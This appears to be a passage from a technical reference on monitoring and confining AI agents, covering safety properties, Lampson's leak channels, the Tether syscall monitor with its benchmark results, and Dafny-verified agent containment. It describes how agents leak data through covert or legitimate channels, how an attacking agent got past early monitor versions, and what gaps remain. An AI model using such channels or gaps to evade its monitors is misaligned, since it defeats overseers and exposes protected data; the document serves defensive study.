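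Channels that bypass the interface are easy to overlook. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), gives the example of a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. A checker enforces this rule only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program could send a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in the system. On several occasions in 2026, AI agents under test or in training reached systems outside their intended environment. OpenAI describes one of these in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

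### What a monitor can enforce

Even if every action passes the checker, there are rules it cannot enforce. Schneider considers monitors that observe a system's steps and stop the system just before it would break a rule. The monitor knows what has happened so far, but not what will happen next or what would have happened in other circumstances. It follows that:

1. The monitor has to judge each trace on its own, without comparing it with other possible traces.
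2. If a trace so far is unacceptable, every continuation of it is too. The monitor can't let a bad trace continue in the hope that later steps will put it right, because the system might stop first.
3. If a trace is unacceptable, it becomes so after a finite number of steps. Otherwise, there would be no step at which to stop it.

These conditions together define a safety property, so this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties. That is why the airline's gate could not guarantee refunds.

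A checker also can't enforce some safety properties. Suppose the airline requires that no customer wait more than ten minutes for a reply. Any violation shows in a finite trace, but the checker can't prevent one by stopping the agent, because the customer would still be waiting.

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker prove that a more powerful monitor, which can suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf, can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. Suppose a shop's agent must never leave a payment without a matching delivery order. A trace that ends just after the payment breaks this rule, but placing the order next could repair it, so the rule is not a safety property. A monitor could enforce it by holding the payment back until the agent places the order, then releasing both, so that no payment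 goes through without an order.

The *Kairos* design has this kind of power because it can delay an effect and release it later. This helps only when the delay is harmless. A monitor can't hold back a database lookup if the agent needs the result to choose its next step. The monitors that Ligatti and colleagues study, like Schneider's, still observe only one trace at a time.

### Why one trace cannot show a leak

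Judging traces one at a time is a serious limitation for rules about secrets. Suppose the airline's agent knows whether a customer is ill and must not reveal this to a travel company. Here are the replies that two agents would give:

| | Customer is ill | Customer is well |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | "Request received" | "Request received" |
| Agent B | "Request received" | "Request approved" |

Suppose agent A sends the same reply whether or not the customer is ill, while agent B sends that reply only when the customer is ill. A's reply reveals nothing about the customer's health, but anyone who knows how B behaves can infer the illness from B's reply. When the customer is ill, both agents produce the same trace, so a monitor that accepts it misses B's leak, and one that rejects it raises a false alarm about A. Whether information flows depends on what the agent would have said if the customer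 were healthy, which is not in the trace.

Stopping some runs can even create a leak. If an agent picks "Request approved" or "Request received" at random, its reply reveals nothing about the customer's health. But if a monitor blocks "Request approved" for ill customers and "Request received" for healthy ones, the remaining replies reveal who is ill, just as B's do. By contrast, Schneider points out that removing runs can never violate a safety property.

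In practice, monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule that prevents any leak, such as forbidding all messages once the agent has read anything secret. The information-flow labels described earlier work similarly, which is why they block so many legitimate tasks.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asks how to run an untrusted program on private data without letting it pass the data to its owner. He notes that a program that gives wrong results at least leaves evidence for a complaint, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. He sorts the possible leaks into three classes:

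- Storage channels: the program writes something that its owner can read later, such as a file.
- Legitimate channels: the program hides data in an output it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services.
- Covert channels: the program uses something that was never meant to carry information, such as its effect on the speed of the computer.

Total isolation, in which the program keeps no memory between uses and never calls another program, would prevent leaks. But Lampson calls this quite impractical, since even reading a file involves a call to the operating system. His more practical rule lets the program call others if each is either confined too or trusted not to leak.

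The bill can still leak information. If it can be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, each bill can carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Lampson's solution is to let the customer determine the bill, for example by calculating it from a published formula. This works because the customer can know in advance what the bill should be. The same solution would be much harder to apply to an AI agent's emails, because people use the agent to decide what to write.

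To block covert channels, the operating system would have to make the program's effect on the computer match what the customer specified, perhaps by slowing the program down. The customer could instead accept some leakage and limit how much information these channels can carry. Lampson doubts there is a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little effect on efficiency, but that closing covert channels seems to reduce performance unreasonably.

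### Running a command before allowing it

None of these limits prevents a checker from handling opaque tools better than by reading their arguments. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a monitor for coding agents that can run any shell command. It processes each command as follows:

1. It runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, so any changes stay separate from the real files.
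2. It records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write data or connect to a network. A proxy holds back each outgoing network request.
3. It translates the system calls into a short list of abstract actions, such as copying a file or uploading it. There are 11 kinds.
4. It checks these actions against a policy written in Lean.
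5. If the policy allows all of them, it applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards them.

The proxy has to allow or block a network request while the command is still running, based on the actions recorded so far, because the monitor can discard a changed file but can't take back a sent message.

In their main example, a company lets an agent upload a status report to GitHub, a website for sharing code, but the agent must not upload the company's inventory. Every file has a label, which starts as Sensitive for the inventory and Public for the report. The rule allows an upload only if the file's label is Public.

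| Command | Inferred action | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | upload(report, GitHub) | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | upload(report, GitHub) | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so no rule about the text of a single command could allow one and block the other. The monitor can, because copying the inventory also copied its label. If the agent had copied the inventory to a temporary file first, the label would have carried over each time. The agent could still upload an unrelated public file.

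A rule about past events could also catch this, but it would have to describe each chain of copies. Sistla and colleagues show that Dogwood, an Amazon language for such rules, needs a separate pattern for every sequence of copying actions. With m kinds of copying action and chains of up to k copies, that makes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns, or 120 for three kinds and up to four copies. One broad rule could instead block the upload of any file written after someone read the inventory, but it would also block the unrelated public file.

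### How the monitor tracks data

The monitor also keeps a label T for everything the agent itself has read. Leaving out some details about folders, the main updates are:

```
copy(a, b):  label(b) becomes label(a)
read(a):     T becomes T ⊔ label(a)
write(b):    label(b) becomes label(b) ⊔ T
```

As before, ⊔ gives the higher secrecy and the lower trust of two labels. T becomes Sensitive if a command displays the inventory, but stays the same if the command only copies it, because the contents then never reach the language model. Once T is Sensitive, the fuller version of the upload rule stops the agent from uploading even a public file to GitHub, and none of the 11 actions lowers T.

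System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not how it used the data. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the monitor counts this as a data flow from the first to the second, even if the script wrote something unrelated. This keeps the monitor from missing a flow between files whose reads and writes it has recorded, but it also causes false alarms. For example, a command that searches every file on the computer for a word opens the secret ones too, so the monitor treats the agent as having read them.

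### What the 100% detection rate covers

Sistla and colleagues tested the monitor on recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In each run, an agent does a software task, sometimes with a harmful side task as well. They replayed the recorded commands inside the monitor and compared its results with those of Auto Mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code in which a language model judges each action. Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge, and in one version it also received the formal policy.

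| | Tether | Auto Mode | Auto Mode with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped, MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 (100%) | 86.9% | 82.4% |
| Legitimate runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 35.3% | 14.7% |
| Attacks stopped, LinuxArena | 145 of 145 (100%) | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| Legitimate runs blocked, LinuxArena | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) | 5.7% | 1.7% |

The monitor did much better than the model judge on MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, the judge with the policy missed two attacks but blocked only a third as many legitimate runs. The judge did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts because it read only the commands that started the scripts.

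These figures cover only runs in which the monitor could trace and interpret every action. The researchers left out three groups:

| Why the run was left out | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena | What the monitor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the harm requires understanding content | 28.2% | 22.1% | Nothing |
| The run uses background programs or databases | 36.3% | 71.5% | Ban these operations |
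| The run could not be replayed | Not reported | Not reported | Unknown |

The first group contains harmful acts that take a permitted form, such as writing malicious code into a file the agent may edit. In the second, the monitor can detect that an agent is using a database, but not which data it reads or changes. It could block all database use, but the researchers don't report how many legitimate runs that would stop.

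The paper doesn't give the counts behind these percentages or make clear whether they are shares of all replayable runs or only of the runs left out. If they are shares of all replayable runs, the 100% detection rate applies to only 35.5% of replayable attacks on MonitoringBenchHonest and 6.4% on LinuxArena. With the ban, the monitor could then stop at most 71.8% and 77.9%, respectively. If they are shares only of the runs left out, the overall rates would be higher, but we can't calculate them without knowing how many runs were left out. Either way, the monitor would not stop 100% of the attacks in the benchmarks.

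The comparison with Auto Mode has the same bias, because the researchers chose runs that their own monitor could handle. A model judge might catch some attacks that depend on content. The researchers also revised the policy after trying it on benchmark runs, so it might block more legitimate runs on new tasks. Because they replayed recorded runs, the test can't show whether an agent would have found another way to finish its work after a block.

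Of the 74 legitimate runs that the monitor blocked, 50 involved changes to protected files that weren't requested in the task, and 7 involved websites that weren't listed in it. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 blocks correct under the policy and suggest that the monitor could ask the user instead. The other 17 blocks came from commands that opened secret files, such as the search described above.

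Across both benchmarks, the monitor blocked 4.7% of legitimate runs. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, it would stop all 10 attacks in 10,000 runs but also about 465 legitimate runs, so only about 2% of its blocks would be justified.

### What is proved and what is only tested

The Lean proofs cover the policy, but not the step that works out what a command did.

| Part of the system | Basis for trusting it |
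|---|---|
| The policy language behaves as intended, for example so that adding a permissive rule can't cancel a denial | Lean proof |
| The benchmark policy meets seven requirements, for example that secret data never reaches the agent | Lean proof covering every finite sequence of abstract actions |
| The inferred actions match what the command did | Random tests and attacks by another agent |
| Operating-system kernel, system-call tracer, disposable file layer and network proxy | Assumed to work |
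| Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime | Assumed to work |
| The labels and permitted websites for each task | Chosen by the researchers from the task description |

The trusted computing base includes the inference step as well as the components the researchers assume work. If the inference step misses a copy, the sensitive file keeps its Public label, and the policy applies its rules correctly to that label and allows an upload that should have been blocked. The proofs remain valid because they cover only the list of actions the policy receives.

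The researchers tested this step by fuzzing, which means running it on many randomly generated cases. A program generates a random chain of file operations and works out the correct list of abstract actions. It also turns the chain into a real script, choosing a random method to carry out each operation. The monitor runs the script, and the program compares the verdict and the final labels with the correct ones. A mismatch means there is a bug, but there may still be bugs even if the program finds no mismatches.

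They also instructed another agent, based on Gemini 3.8 Flash, to get past the monitor. The agent had 10 tasks, of which five involved sending out a protected file and five involved changing one. Against the first version of the monitor, 40% of attacks succeeded. After the researchers fixed the gaps they found, the rate fell to 0% against the third version.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The attacks involved one model in a simple environment, and the same model, in a separate role, discarded any command it judged out of scope. Anderson's warning about attack teams that find no flaws also applies here. An advantage of the checker over a learned judge is that each successful attack reveals a specific gap that programmers can close.

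Parts of the prototype would need more work before practical use. It reads encrypted web traffic only for websites the researchers simulated, and its tracing method slowed the experiments considerably. It also blocks some fast ways of transferring data because they bypass the system calls it records.

### Proving properties of the framework

Tether observes the effects of tools that can do almost anything. The opposite approach is to give the agent only a few narrow actions and prove that the software around the model enforces the rules for all of them. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this for PocketFlow, a very small agent framework.

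The proof assumes nothing about the model except that each output is one of the framework's defined actions. It represents the model in Dafny, the program verifier that SOTERIA uses, as a procedure with no code inside. Dafny must then allow for any action the procedure might return, including the worst possible one at every step.

They write Π(s, a, e, s′) for the safety rule, where s is the state before a step, a is the action the model requests, e is the effect the framework produces, and s′ is the state afterwards. If the framework refuses an action, e is "no effect". The proof has two parts:

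1. A simple specification of the framework obeys the rule for every possible sequence of actions.
2. Each step of a detailed model of the framework matches a step of the specification, with the same action and a corresponding effect.

The initial state of the framework's model matches the specification's, and every step preserves the match, so the rule holds at every step whatever the language model outputs. This extends the argument from the beginning of this reference, that ψ(C(f(x))) holds for any f, to a series of actions.

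For PocketFlow, the proof establishes three things about every run:

- Every path the agent reads from begins with the name of its permitted folder.
- Every tool it calls is on an approved list.
- The number of steps never exceeds a limit.

The first statement is about the text of the path. The file that the computer opens for that path depends on the operating system, which the proof doesn't cover.

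Dafny also compiles the verified code into the Python program that runs. The trusted computing base still includes Dafny and its compiler, the safety rule, the definitions that connect the two models, and the code that turns the language model's text into an action. The proof doesn't cover timing, hardware faults or concurrency.

The proof's main assumption is what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, a form of complete mediation meaning that the agent can affect the outside world only through the framework. The proof can't establish this. If the agent can open a network connection without going through the framework, the theorem still holds for the framework but doesn't protect anyone from what the agent sends. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox.

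### When a proof is about nothing

Writing the specification and proof by hand would take a lot of work, so Moon and Varshney had language models write them. In the normal version of their method, the model that writes the safety rule can't read the framework's code, because they worried that it would otherwise write a rule that just described what the code does. They ran this version and one with access to the code on two example agents, and Dafny accepted every proof.

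Each set of specifications and proofs also had to pass three tests. Dafny had to be able to read it, reject a version of the proof with most of its content removed, and reject a version with a plausible mistake. These tests check whether the proof is trivial.

One of the proofs did not restrict which documents the agent could read, although all three tests passed. The agent could read documents from an approved list, but the template for the safety rule only had places to record files and tool calls. The model without access to the code recorded each document as a tool call, so the rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" restricted which documents the agent could read. The model with access correctly distinguished documents from tool calls and left the record of tool calls empty, so the same rule held for every run, whichever documents the agent read.

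This resembles the rules that can never fire in a badly translated policy, except that here a machine-checked proof hides the problem. Moon and Varshney suggest also testing whether each part of the rule applies to something that can happen.

Their example is also much simpler than most agents in use, since its interface has only four kinds of action. They expect larger frameworks to need more proof cases but have not tried one. A wide interface would also weaken the result. If the approved list includes a tool that runs any shell command, the proof shows only that the agent called an approved tool, not what the command did.
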